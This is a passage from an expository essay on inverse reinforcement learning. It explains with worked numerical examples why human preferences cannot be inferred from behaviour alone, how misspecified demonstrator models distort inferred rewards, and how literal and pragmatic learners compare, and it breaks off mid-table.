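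Readers of Armstrong's forum post argued that a few restrictions of this kind would be enough. One argued that if someone picks up a knife in the kitchen and makes a sandwich, we can rule out any reward function that implies they wanted to stab themselves instead. Armstrong replied that very many wrong reward functions would pass such tests, and that adding enough examples to exclude them all would amount to writing the right one by hand. Another reader proposed looking for a simple reward function that the person is good at achieving, then noted that this tends to find simple instrumental subgoals (steps towards other goals), such as maximising entropy.

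The assumption that people act near-optimally can also be false where it matters most. In the same discussion, someone asked what a learner should infer if people, for reasons nobody yet understands, are making the future worse than random actions would. A learner that assumes near-optimality would infer that people want the bad future.

Even perfectly optimal behaviour is ambiguous if the learner doesn't know what the person believes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show this for AI agents. In their example, a medical system has learned the effects of two treatments, and an observer who knows that it wants patients to recover tries to predict which it would choose for patients whose blood pressure another drug has fixed at one level. Two different models of the disease fit everything the observer has seen but lead to different choices.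 The data narrow the possible range of the system's estimate of the second treatment's advantage in recovery rate from between −1 and 1 to between −0.4 and 0.8, which still includes values favouring either treatment.

### Agreement about mistakes

People judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and argue that people must therefore share normative assumptions. Their theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so people can't have worked these assumptions out from behaviour alone.

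If people share assumptions about what counts as a preference and what counts as a bias, they could pass them on by labelling examples. In Armstrong's optimistic case, a few labels teach the learner roughly what a preference is, and it can then learn much more about preferences and biases from psychology papers, novels and everyday conversation. In his pessimistic case, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few labels to separate. Being swayed by an irrelevant number, for instance, works much like having a taste for something and has little in common with hindsight bias. The learner would then classify the labelled examples correctly but make mistakes on others.

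A cleverer learner wouldn't necessarily do better in the pessimistic case. To a learner without the right categories, a psychology paper is just more behaviour, something a person with certain goals chose to write. The learner might try to copy the mental process by which people interpret each other, but it would first have to find that process among everything else in the brain, which raises the same problem. Armstrong doesn't claim to know which case is closer to the truth, and the disagreement seems to be about how human minds are organised, which the theorem doesn't settle.

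### Evidence other than actions

What people approve of often differs from what they do. Someone who keeps putting off a paper may approve of a plan to start it today. A reader of Armstrong's 2020 post suggested comparing approval with behaviour, arguing that preferences should affect both equally while many biases affect them differently. This is probably useful in practice, but it shows only that the two differ. The learner still has to assume which is closer to what the person wants, and would miss biases that affect both equally.

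Another source of evidence is the process that produces the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a very strong hand who calls when her opponent bets confidently. She may want to win money, in which case she estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls if they are above 50 per cent. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing, in which case she estimates her chances from his behaviour and calls if they are below 50 per cent. Her action is the same either way, but examining her decision procedure could show which goal she has.

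That works if we know what each part of the procedure represents. In a computer program, we may learn this from the variable names, but a brain has no such labels. Even when we fully understand a procedure, we can disagree about how to interpret it. Armstrong's forum post describes an agent that presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then presses a different button. Although we know the entire algorithm, the switch could be overriding the agent's preference, releasing the agent from a constraint, or changing what it enjoys.

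### Narrow tasks

Christiano accepts that IRL can work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people are roughly rational and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. He doubts that it would work for designing a city or running a company.

Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* describes a system that learns only someone's immediate aims, such as scheduling a Tuesday appointment without inconveniencing anyone. The system corrects only what the person would recognise as errors. The theorem still applies, but the normative assumptions the system needs are uncontroversial, because people seldom disagree about what counts as a scheduling mistake.

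The obvious limitation of narrow learning is that a very capable system could make far better long-term plans than any human, and judging those plans requires knowing what people want in the long run. The essay argues that narrow learning may still go further than it seems. A system could learn that people want to stay in control of their AI systems, gain resources and understand their own values better, and it could pursue these aims with great ingenuity without settling any deeper question. It could also help people deliberate, removing errors along the way. This argument depends on the system learning a reliable concept of human control, and the essay concedes that the relationship between the narrow problem and the ambitious one is poorly understood.

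### Keeping a set of reward functions

A learner can also admit that it doesn't know the reward function and keep every one that fits its assumptions. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do this for several imperfect people who share a reward function. They don't model how each person errs. They only declare a limit, ε_k, on how much reward person k loses compared with the best possible behaviour. The *feasible reward set* contains every reward function r that satisfies

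max over d of (r·d) − r·d_k ≤ ε_k for every person k.

Here d_k records how often person k takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted, and r·d_k is the average reward this earns. The maximum is over everything a person could do in that environment.

Suppose the rewards for the café and the park add up to 1. One person turns left, towards the café, on 70 per cent of trips, and we assume that they lose at most 0.1 per trip on average. If the café is worth D more than the park, their right turns lose them 0.3D on average, so D is at most 0.33. If the park is worth D more, their left turns lose them 0.7D, so D is at most 0.14. A second person turns left on 90 per cent of trips, and we assume a limit of 0.05 for them. Adding this person cuts the park's greatest possible advantage to 0.06, while the café's stays at 0.33. The learner still can't tell which place is better, but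 it would lose at most 0.06 by choosing the café.

Adding another person can shrink the set but never enlarge it. Kim and colleagues prove that the set can converge to reward functions that make the truly best behaviour optimal, even if nobody demonstrates anything close to that behaviour. This requires the declared limits to be correct and tight, and every seriously wrong reward function to break at least one of them.

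They tested this on a grid with 20 hidden shortcuts, where each simulated person knew about only one. The error in the inferred reward, measured by how much the best behaviour would lose under it, fell from 0.389 with one person to 0.043 with 20. For maximum-entropy IRL, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. In a second test, they trained a small language model on five simulated demonstrators, each able to use only one of five arithmetic tools. With all five demonstrators, the model scored correct answers above nearly correct ones 75 per cent of the time, against an average of 32 per cent for maximum entropy. In both tests the demonstrators' gaps in knowledge complemented one another, which suits the method.

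The declared limits are normative assumptions. Suppose someone wants only the café but confuses left and right, and so turns right on 70 per cent of trips. They lose 0.7 per trip, so a declared limit of 0.1 would exclude their true reward function. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may be unknown in practice, and suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance. The set of reward functions that fit the limits also always includes one that values everything equally, since no behaviour loses anything under it. To avoid choosing that one, Kim and colleagues pick the reward function that most favours the demonstrators over some baseline behaviour, which they have to assume is worse.

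A learner that keeps a set of possible reward functions must act on it by picking one, preparing for the worst one, or averaging over them all. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, favour averaging. They point out, however, that treating all reward functions within fixed limits as equally likely makes some policies more likely to be optimal than others before the learner has seen any behaviour. They adjust the weights to make every policy equally likely to be optimal, then plan for the average reward function. Their method assumes a known demonstrator model, such as optimality or noisy rationality, so it addresses the ambiguity that remains when the model is known but does not solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

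### Testing for bias by intervention

A learner that can change what happens to a person may find out more than one that only watches. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) study someone who repeatedly chooses between options that succeed or fail, and learns from the results. An observer sees the choices but not the results, and has to work out whether the person perceives the results correctly.

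Suppose two restaurants serve good meals 50 and 20 per cent of the time. A biased diner recognises every good meal but mistakes 40 per cent of bad meals for good ones, so the restaurants seem to serve good meals 70 and 52 per cent of the time. An unbiased diner lives in another town, where the true rates are 70 and 52 per cent. If both diners start with the same beliefs and choose by the same rule, any given sequence of choices is as likely from one as from the other. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only the choices can do no better than guess which diner is biased. Their simulated observers were right 50 per cent of the time, even after 800 choices.

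The result is different for *confirmation bias*, where the more people already trust an option, the more often they overlook its failures. The observer can make a trusted option fail several times in a row. An unbiased person gives up on it, while a biased one keeps choosing it. Biechy and colleagues prove that a finite run of failures can separate the two as reliably as required, provided the person initially trusted the option enough. In simulations where the observer could also dictate the choices, biased and unbiased people behaved almost entirely differently after 16 rounds. When the observer could interfere only if the person chose the option freely, this took 27 rounds, but unbiased people experienced an average of 9.6 failures instead of 16.1.

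This test doesn't work for every bias. If someone sometimes misses a success but never mistakes a failure for one, forced failures reveal nothing. Nobody yet knows whether observation alone could detect confirmation bias. The researchers consider 16 forced failures far too disruptive for real use and think systems should never fabricate outcomes.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies when the observer can intervene, because Christiano's complete table already contains the person's reaction to every possible test. Intervention works here because the observer assumes in advance that everyone wants good meals and that only one kind of bias is possible. Without those assumptions, the observer couldn't tell whether a diner who goes back after 16 bad dinners is biased or likes the waiter.

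## How accurate does the model of the demonstrator have to be?

No demonstrator model will match real people exactly, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward function. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, conclude that it usually does, so better models of people should lead to better inferences. By contrast, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors. The two groups' theorems are compatible, but they make different assumptions about the reward function and about where the learner will use it.

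### When a small error stays small

Hong and colleagues describe the reward function by a list of numbers, θ. The person follows a policy π*, the learner assumes a policy π̃, and the learner picks the parameters θ̃ that make the observed actions most probable. The reward error is the squared distance between θ̃ and the true parameters θ*. The model's error in a given state is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

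D(π* ‖ π̃) = Σ π*(a | s, θ*) log [π*(a | s, θ*) / π̃(a | s, θ*)]

The sum runs over actions. The divergence is zero if the model gives every action its true probability, and large if the person often takes actions to which the model gives very low probability. Both policies use the true θ*, so the divergence measures how well the model would predict the person's actions if the learner already knew what the person wanted.

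Their first theorem applies when actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close to the model as we like, but whose reward function the learner gets badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible.

In their example, someone picks a point between 0 and 1. They value points near 1 if θ is near 1, and points near 0 if θ is near 0. The learner sees them pick 1 and infers that θ is near 1. But when θ is near 0, this person is a billion times as likely as the model predicts to pick a point in a tiny interval around 1. If the interval is 10⁻¹² wide, this quirk affects about 3 choices in 10,000 and the divergence is only about 0.006, but the learner's estimate is still almost as wrong as it could be.

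Hong and colleagues think such a person is unlikely to exist, because the proof places the quirk exactly where the demonstrations are. The learner in the example also sees only one very rare choice, and a larger sample of the same person's choices would point to the right answer.

Their second theorem is more hopeful, and it requires the policies to be *strongly log-concave*. Suppose we plot the logarithm of an action's probability against a reward parameter. Strong log-concavity means that the curve bends downwards everywhere, by at least some fixed amount c, so it has at most one peak. As the parameter rises, an action can become more probable and then less probable, but it can't recover after that. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. Under this condition,

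E ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) E D(π* ‖ π̃),

where the average on the left is over possible sets of demonstrations and the average on the right is over the states the person visits. With plenty of data, the reasoning is short:

1. The learner chose θ̃ because it gives the person's actions the highest average log-probability. The curve bends by at least c, so moving from θ̃ to θ* lowers this average by at least (c/2)‖θ̃ − θ*‖².
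2. No model can give the person's actions a higher average log-probability than the person's own policy does. At θ*, the assumed model falls short of that maximum by exactly the divergence.
3. Moving from θ̃ to θ* therefore can't lower the average by more than the divergence, which gives the bound.

Hong and colleagues assume that both the person's policy and the learner's model are log-concave. These steps require only the learner's model to be log-concave, and a designer can check that without knowing how people behave.

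The junction between the café and the park illustrates the bound. Let D be how much more the person values a left turn than a right turn. With β = 1, they turn left with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−D), and the curvature is p(1 − p). If D can lie anywhere between −2 and 2, c is 0.105. Suppose D is 2, but the person is slightly noisier than the learner assumes, with a β of 0.87. They turn left 85 per cent of the time instead of 88, a divergence of 0.0040, and the learner infers that D is 1.74. The squared error is 0.068, just under the bound of 0.077.

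If D could be as high as 6, c would fall to 0.0025 and the bound would rise to 3.3, which is almost no help. The curve is nearly flat at D = 6, so someone who hardly ever errs reveals little about how strong their preference is.

Log-concavity can also fail in ordinary situations. Hong and colleagues describe a 3 × 3 grid in which moving up from the centre is worth θ or 10 − θ, whichever is larger. Moving up is the best action if θ is at most 4 or at least 6, but not in between. If the alternative is worth 6, a noisily rational person with β = 1 moves up with probability 0.88 when θ is 2, 0.27 when it is 5, and 0.88 when it is 8, so the curve dips in the middle. A learner that observes the person moving up can't distinguish a low θ from a high one, and a tiny flaw in its model could switch the estimate from one to the other.

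For two particular errors, a false belief about what actions do and a wrong discount rate, Hong and colleagues prove that the divergence grows at most in proportion to the size of the error. The multipliers are large, though. For the discount rate, the limit is

2|A| R_max |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)),

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max the largest reward. With five actions, rewards of up to 3, and a learner that assumes 0.98 when the person discounts at 0.97, this comes to 500. A model with a divergence anywhere near 500 would be useless. The result shows that the error vanishes as the two rates converge, but not that 0.98 is close enough to 0.97.

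### Tests with simulated and real people

Hong and colleagues then measured how reward errors grow in practice. In three small grids, a simulated person could head past lava to a distant goal worth 3 or settle for a nearer waypoint worth 1. Moves went astray 30 per cent of the time. The learner assumed the person was noisily rational and had to infer the goal's value, given that it was between 1 and 4. In one set of tests, the person underestimated how often moves go astray, and so was too keen on the distant goal. In another, the person discounted later rewards too heavily, and so favoured the waypoint.

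In both sets, whenever the divergence was small, the reward error was small too. The divergence also predicted the reward error better than the size of the bias did. For example, the same false belief caused a larger reward error in one grid than in the other two, and it also changed the person's behaviour more in that grid.

The researchers also used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The learner knew everything except the pad's horizontal position. Results were similar for simulated players who misjudged the engine's power and for players who had not finished learning the game.

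In the test with real behaviour, ten people played a version with simpler controls. They generally failed to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off-centre. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate the pooled demonstrations and treated this policy as the true demonstrator. The learner's model was a mixture of the imitation policy and near-optimal play. As the imitation policy's share rose, the divergence and the reward error both fell, and there was no sign that a small model error caused a large reward error.

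These results are encouraging, but the conditions were easy. Each test had only one unknown number, and in the human test the learner's model also moved in a straight line towards the truth. Someone improving a model in practice is more likely to fix one error and leave several others. The theorem shows that refining the model lowers the upper bound on the reward error, but the error itself can still rise for a while below that bound. This is weaker than Hong and colleagues' claim that, under their assumptions, refining the model will steadily improve the reward.

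### What the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate want a guarantee that holds for every possible reward function. Their framework, from *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treats a demonstrator model as a function f that turns a reward function into a policy. If people act according to a different function g, a learner that assumes f and has unlimited data will infer a reward function R_h for which f(R_h) = g(R*), where R* is the true reward function. The model f is robust to g if R_h is always equivalent to R*.

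The paper uses "equivalent" in two senses. Two reward functions may have the same best policies in a given environment or, more strictly, they may rank all policies in the same order. The ranking stays the same only under three kinds of change: multiplying all rewards by a positive number, moving reward between earlier and later steps in a way that cancels out after discounting, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward.

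| Demonstrator model | Departures that leave the best policies correct | Departures that leave the whole ranking correct |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | None | None |
| Noisy rationality | Any behaviour in which every action has some chance and the best actions are the most probable | A wrong β only |
| Soft optimality | No simple description | A wrong β only |

*What each standard model tolerates, from Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning.*

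So a learner that assumes noisy rationality tolerates a demonstrator's mistakes much better than one that assumes perfect optimality. When the person presses a random key on a tenth of their choices, a few of these slips can mislead the learner, but with enough data it will still identify the best policy. More data doesn't guarantee this for the tourists who trusted the misprinted map, because their most frequent turn was the wrong one. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) summarises this research as showing that a wrong demonstrator model almost always produces a wrong reward function. That claim is too strong for noisy rationality if the aim is to find the best policy in the same environment.

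As mentioned earlier, none of these models tolerates a wrong discount rate or a wrong assumption about the effects of actions, but that result applies when the best policies must match exactly. The researchers expected nearly correct values to give similar reward functions, but when they later measured the size of the error, they found no guarantee of this.

### How a tiny error in the discount rate can reverse a preference

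Skalse and Abate use an environment in which someone can go straight to a destination or stop at one place on the way to explain the problem. Suppose the person discounts at 0.90 per step, but a learner assumes 0.89. The direct route is worth 5 more to the person than the detour, and the second leg of the detour carries no reward.

Under this assumption, the person's behaviour fits both the true reward function and a very different one, in which the first leg is worth 890 less and the second leg 1,000 more. These changes cancel at a discount rate of 0.89, since −890 + 0.89 × 1,000 = 0, but at the person's real rate they add 10 to the detour's value, since −890 + 0.90 × 1,000 = 10. The detour is then worth 5 more than the direct route, so an assistant that planned with the second reward function at the correct rate would send the person the wrong way. A more accurate guess wouldn't rule this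 out, because if the learner had assumed 0.8999, changes about a hundred times larger would have had the same effect.

Wrong assumptions about the effects of actions cause similar trouble. For example, a grid could be so slippery that someone who tries to go right is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. The other directions work the same way. One reward function gives 3 for a step straight to the right and −3 for a step straight to the left. Another gives −3 for a step straight to the right and 3 for either diagonal step to the right, with the signs reversed for steps to the left. On the slippery grid, trying to go right earns an average of 1 under both reward functions and trying to go left earns −1, so they lead to identical behaviour. On a grid with good grip, every step goes straight, so the first reward function favours going right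 and the second favours going left.

Skalse and Abate measure the size of such errors with a distance between reward functions. The ordinary distance between two lists of numbers can be misleading. If one person values the café at 0.01 and the park at 0, and another reverses those values, the numbers are almost identical but the preferences are opposite. Their measure first removes every difference that can't affect the ranking of policies, then scales the two reward functions to the same length and halves the distance between them. The result is 0 for identical rankings and 1 for opposite ones. Almost any two unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart.

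Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed discount rate or effects of actions are wrong by any amount, none of the standard models can guarantee an error below 0.5 in the inferred reward function. In the worst case, the inferred reward function may be no closer to the truth than an unrelated one.

A third theorem covers small departures of any kind from the model. If a small change in the reward function always causes only a small change in behaviour, as under noisy rationality, then an arbitrarily small departure from the model can almost completely reverse the ranking of policies. At the junction with β = 1, a person turns left 50.5 per cent of the time if a left turn is worth 0.02 more to them, and 49.5 per cent of the time if a right turn is worth 0.02 more. A departure of one percentage point is therefore enough to reverse the inferred preference.

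The practical harm is small, because a person this close to indifferent would lose only 0.02 by going to the wrong place. The error is the largest possible under the distance measure because the loss is measured relative to what is at stake. But the theorem matters for more than trivial preferences. It still holds if every reward function must be large, since large rewards can cancel each other, as the 890 and the 1,000 nearly did. Someone who cares a great deal but chooses carelessly can also look indifferent.

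### Why both results can be true

The reward function with the extra 1,000 violates the condition of the encouraging theorem. If two reward functions give every action the same probability under the learner's model, the curve is flat in the direction from one to the other, so c is zero and the bound of 2/c times the divergence is infinite.

Hong and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that a single set of parameters fits the data best, and they treat ambiguity as a separate problem from misspecification. Skalse and Abate object that real problems rarely have a unique best fit, and their results about the discount rate and the effects of actions depend on this ambiguity. A wrong discount rate is harmful because it changes which reward functions the learner can't tell apart.

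Much therefore depends on how freely the learner can choose a reward function. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the learner could adjust only the value of a goal or the position of a landing pad, so it could not add rewards that cancel. Skalse and Abate allow a separate reward for every possible step, and they accept that restricting the choice may avoid some of their negative results. In the extreme case where only one step in the environment carries any reward, the discount rate no longer affects which policy is best. However, the restricted set must still include the true reward function, and nobody knows how to ensure that for a person's real preferences.

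Another difference is that Hong and colleagues bound an average over the demonstrations the learner might see, whereas for Skalse and Abate a single bad pair of reward functions rules out a guarantee, even if the learner would do well in nearly every other case. A learner whose prior favours small rewards, for example, would be unlikely to choose a function with rewards of −890 on one step and 1,000 on the next. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a high-probability guarantee is possible if there are no bad pairs among the likely reward functions. Their theorems show that a nearly correct model isn't enough by itself for a guarantee, but they don't show how often inference fails.

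It also matters where the learner will use the reward function it has inferred. Hong and colleagues measure the distance between reward parameters. They prove nothing about performance in a new environment, because some environments magnify even a small difference between two reward functions. But new environments are where cancelling rewards do the most harm.

Villin and colleagues offer a partial remedy. They use the same notion of curvature to measure how much the demonstrations in each environment reveal about each aspect of the reward function. Where the curvature is zero, only demonstrations in another environment can help. Their learner tries every available environment once, then repeatedly selects the one that should add the most information. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn a reward function that transferred equally well. This reduces the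 ambiguity that makes a wrong model so dangerous, but it doesn't correct the model. When the person doesn't act as the learner assumes, an extra error remains that is proportional to how far the person falls short of optimal behaviour.

Hong and colleagues' optimism therefore seems justified when a few numbers can describe everything a person might want and the learner will stay in the environment where it observed the person. Many practical tasks meet these conditions. Skalse and Abate's assumptions are more realistic for a system meant to learn someone's preferences in general and act on them in unfamiliar situations. For such a system, a demonstrator model that is merely close offers little protection against learning the wrong reward.

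### Better predictions, worse inferences

It would help if designers could at least tell which of two demonstrator models is better. The obvious test is to see which one predicts people's behaviour more accurately, but Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, show that the better predictor can be worse at inferring goals. Their proof is a small numerical example, which we can translate to the junction. Someone there turns left, hesitates or turns right, and on nine occasions we know which place they wanted:

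| Goal | Turned left | Hesitated | Turned right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Café (3 times) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Park (6 times) | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Two demonstrator models both predict that people who want the café turn left with probability 2/3 and hesitate with probability 1/3. Model A predicts that people who want the park turn right with probability 2/3 and hesitate with probability 1/3, which matches the data exactly. Model B incorrectly predicts that they turn right with probability 1/3 and hesitate with probability 2/3.

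The *predictive likelihood* is the probability a model assigns to the nine actions, given the goals. It is (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³, or 0.0033, for model A and (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)⁵, or 0.0008, for model B. Model A therefore assigns four times as much probability to the observed actions.

The *inferential likelihood* is the probability that a learner using the model gives to the nine true goals after seeing the actions. This example assumes an even prior. Under either model, a left turn can only mean the café and a right turn can only mean the park, so only the three hesitations matter. Under Model A, hesitation is equally likely for both goals, so each true goal gets a probability of 1/2, and the product is 1/8, or 0.125. Under Model B, the park has a probability of 2/3 after a hesitation. The park was the true goal in two of the three cases, so the product is (2/3)² × 1/3, or 0.148. (The paper prints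 an exponent of 3 here, but the data contain only two hesitations on the way to the park.) Model B therefore has the higher inferential likelihood, even though it predicts the actions less well.

The even prior is responsible. The park was the goal on six of the nine occasions, so a prior of one half is too low, and model B happens to compensate by overestimating how often park-goers hesitate. With a prior of 2/3 for the park, model A scores 0.148 and model B only 0.128. So if two of a learner's mistakes partly cancel, correcting only one of them can make its inferences worse.

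A more general reason is that a model's predictive likelihood depends partly on things unrelated to goals. By Bayes' rule, P(action | goal) equals P(goal | action) × P(action) / P(goal), so a model can score well by predicting how common each action is overall, even if it is poor at inferring goals from actions. In Milli and Dragan's experiment with human demonstrators, too, a model that fitted people's behaviour much better inferred their reward functions no more accurately.

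Their example assumes that we know the goals in the test data. We usually don't, so the learner can adjust the reward function to make up for a bad model of the demonstrator. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A learner that infers that the person enjoys boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly 99 per cent of the time. A learner with a perfect model of the goal is right every time, but a small error in its model of how the person pursues the goal could bring its accuracy below 99 per cent.

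Suppose the first learner gives the boring task a probability of 0.99 each day. It then gives the whole record a probability of 0.99⁹⁹ × 0.01, or 0.0037. The second learner has identified the goal correctly, but it gives the person a 6 per cent chance of departing from the plan each day, and they never do. It gives the record a probability of 0.94¹⁰⁰, or 0.0021. The first learner gives the record a higher probability even though it is completely wrong about the person. This happens more easily the longer someone works towards a goal before reaching it.

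One could object that real behaviour is detailed enough for understanding the goal to improve many small predictions. For example, someone studying for an exam reads differently than they would for pleasure. Steinhardt and Evans consider this reasonable but point to the history of language modelling. Linguists had good reason to think that sentences have a tree-like structure, yet the models that predicted the next word best mostly treated text as a simple sequence. The structure affected too few predictions for the more faithful models to predict better overall.

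One suggestion is to concentrate on the predictions most closely tied to the reward function. Suppose a person has spent 99 days on a boring task to reach a goal, and then a short cut appears. A learner that thinks the person enjoys the task will predict that they carry on with it, while a learner that understands the goal will predict that they take the short cut. The learner can find out more about the reward function from this one observation than from the previous 99 days.

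A theory of what someone values could pass every such test and still be false. In Steinhardt and Evans's version of the daily smoker, Bob would keep smoking even if a treatment that always worked were available, perhaps because he is sure that he would relapse. The theory that he values smoking would predict this correctly even if he doesn't value it.

### An experiment that could settle the dispute

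To decide which group is right, we would need to measure how much a person would lose if a machine acted on the inferred reward function in a new environment. Prediction accuracy can't settle the question, and neither group has measured this loss. Hong and colleagues compared inferred parameters with true ones in the environment where the behaviour took place, while Skalse and Abate relied on proofs.

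To measure how accurate the model has to be, researchers could pay people to pursue goals that the researchers choose and the learner doesn't know. They would fit several demonstrator models to people's behaviour in other tasks with known goals, and measure how far each model diverges from how people act. The learner would then use each model to infer the hidden goals from demonstrations in one environment, and a planner would act on the results in many others, with different layouts, controls and delays. The criterion Villin and colleagues use would suit this well. The loss in each new environment is the value of the best policy under the true reward function minus the value of the policy the learner would choose. The score is the largest of these losses, and the average would be worth reporting too.

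If the losses shrink steadily as the divergence falls, even in the worst environments, Hong and colleagues are right about the cases that matter. If models with equally small divergences produce losses ranging from trivial to severe, Skalse and Abate's worst cases occur in practice. The experiment should also vary how many unknown numbers make up the reward function and how many environments the learner observes. The theorems suggest that the losses will be small with few unknowns and several environments, and erratic with many unknowns and only one environment. Nobody yet knows how quickly the losses change from small to erratic between these extremes, and designers need to know this to judge whether a model is accurate enough.

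The researchers would have to assign the goals, since they need to know the right answers. The results would apply to people like Bob only if people pursuing an assigned goal make errors similar to those they make in their own lives.

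## Is it safer to take demonstrations literally?

A demonstrator model can easily be wrong about whether the person is teaching. In Milli and Dragan's example, a robot is always allowed on the pavement and has to infer whether it is also allowed on the grass by watching a person walk to their destination. If the grass is off limits, the person takes the pavement. If the grass is allowed, someone who is just walking takes each route half the time, while someone who is teaching always crosses the grass, because only that shows the robot that it is allowed there.

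Suppose the robot starts with even odds that the grass is fine and sees the person take the pavement. A literal learner lowers that probability to one third, and a pragmatic learner lowers it to zero. Zero is too low if the person was just walking, but if the person was teaching, one third is too high, because taking the pavement was the clearest signal they could give that the grass is not fine.

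To see how much these mistakes matter, suppose crossing the grass gives a reward of 3 if it is fine and −1 if it is off limits, while taking the pavement gives 0. Crossing is then worthwhile if the grass has more than a one in four chance of being fine. After seeing the person on the pavement, the literal learner crosses the grass and the pragmatic learner doesn't.

| Person | Learner | Grass is fine | Grass is off limits | Average |
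|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Pragmatic | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Teaching | Literal | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Just walking | Literal | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Just walking | Pragmatic | 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 |

*The robot's expected reward in a worked version of Milli and Dragan's example.*

### A ranking that holds in every shared task

Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairs come in this order, apart from ties, under three assumptions. First, the person and the learner share a payoff, which can be the reward they collect or the accuracy of the learner's inference. Second, each learner responds as well as possible to the kind of person it assumes. Third, with a literal learner, a person who teaches does at least as well as one who just acts. The proof doesn't require the person to teach optimally.

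Write U(person, learner) for the payoff. The proof takes three lines:

1. U(teacher, pragmatic) ≥ U(teacher, literal), because no learner does better with a teacher than the pragmatic one.
2. U(teacher, literal) ≥ U(literal person, literal), because teaching a literal learner doesn't lower the payoff.
3. U(literal person, literal) ≥ U(literal person, pragmatic), because no learner does better with a literal person than the literal one.

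So a literal learner with a teacher does at least as well as a pragmatic learner with a literal person. Milli and Dragan conclude that the literal assumption is safer when the designer can't tell which kind of person the robot will meet.

This is right about the worst case, since the lowest of the four payoffs belongs to the pragmatic learner. But the two mismatched pairs differ in the person as well as the learner, and a designer chooses only the learner. In the lawn example, wrongly assuming that the person is just walking costs 0.5, and wrongly assuming that they are teaching costs only 0.25. Let q be the share of people who teach, G the pragmatic learner's advantage with them, and L its disadvantage with everyone else. The pragmatic learner is better on average when

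q × G > (1 − q) × L.

Here G is 0.5 and L is 0.25, so the learner that assumes people are teaching does better on average if more than a third of them are. The theorem puts no limit on either G or L, so a designer can't use it to predict which learner will do better on average.

### The test on human demonstrations

To test the learners on real people, Milli and Dragan reused the demonstrations from Ho and colleagues' experiment with coloured tiles. In that experiment, 60 recruits either just played for points or also knew that someone else would learn from their moves. Each learner used these demonstrations to pick the most probable of the eight possible reward functions.

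The pragmatic learner assumed that the teacher values both the points in the grid and any increase in the probability that a literal learner assigns to the true reward function. Milli and Dragan used settings that earlier work had chosen to match these demonstrations, so the model had a good chance of succeeding.

As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic learner did significantly worse with people who were just playing than the literal learner did with people who were teaching. But contrary to the top of the theorem's ranking, the literal learner was slightly more accurate than the pragmatic one even with people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. In this experiment G was therefore about zero or negative, and the literal learner was better, or at least no worse, whatever the share of teachers.

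This doesn't contradict the proof. The pragmatic learner responds as well as possible to a *model* of the teacher, and the first line of the proof holds only if real teachers behave like that model. When Milli and Dragan simulated teachers who did, the pragmatic learner was more accurate than the literal one.

### Teachers who sometimes just act

Milli and Dragan suspected that some of the people they had counted as teachers were not teaching. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7 per cent of those who played only for points, but the teaching model was the better fit for only 70.0 per cent of those with a reason to teach. They then simulated a group in which 70 per cent taught and the rest acted literally. The pragmatic learner's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90 per cent, while the literal learner's hardly changed.

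People may also switch between teaching and acting within one demonstration. A second model therefore chose each move from the teaching model with probability α and from the literal model otherwise. The best single value of α for the whole group was 0.5, and with simulated people at that value, the pragmatic learner's accuracy was 97 per cent. But the best values for individuals tended towards 0 or 1, and when the simulation used those, accuracy again fell to 90 per cent.

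Both mixtures hurt the pragmatic learner more than the literal learner, as Milli and Dragan expected, but not enough to explain the result. At 90 per cent, the pragmatic learner would still have done better. People must therefore have departed from the teaching model in other ways, which Milli and Dragan could not identify.

Even a mixture with an α of 0.99 predicted people's moves far better than the pure teaching model. One likely reason is that people sometimes made moves to which the teaching model gave very low probabilities. If the teaching model gives a move a probability of 0.0001 and the literal model gives it 0.3, adding 1 per cent of the literal model makes the move 31 times as probable. A learner that uses the pure teaching model treats each such move as overwhelming evidence against the true reward function.

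Milli and Dragan tried to remedy this by giving the pragmatic learner the mixture as its model of the person. The mixture fit better, but it made the learner's inferences no more accurate.

### The reply that pragmatic learners are easier to steer

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue in response that a pragmatic robot gives people more control over the outcome, even if its model of them is wrong. We can check this with their block-building task. The squat shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The robot's prior for the squat shape is again 0.2. Teachers who want the tall shape put a block on top, while literal people who want it choose the top or the side at random.

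| Person | Learner | Wants squat shape | Wants tall shape | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
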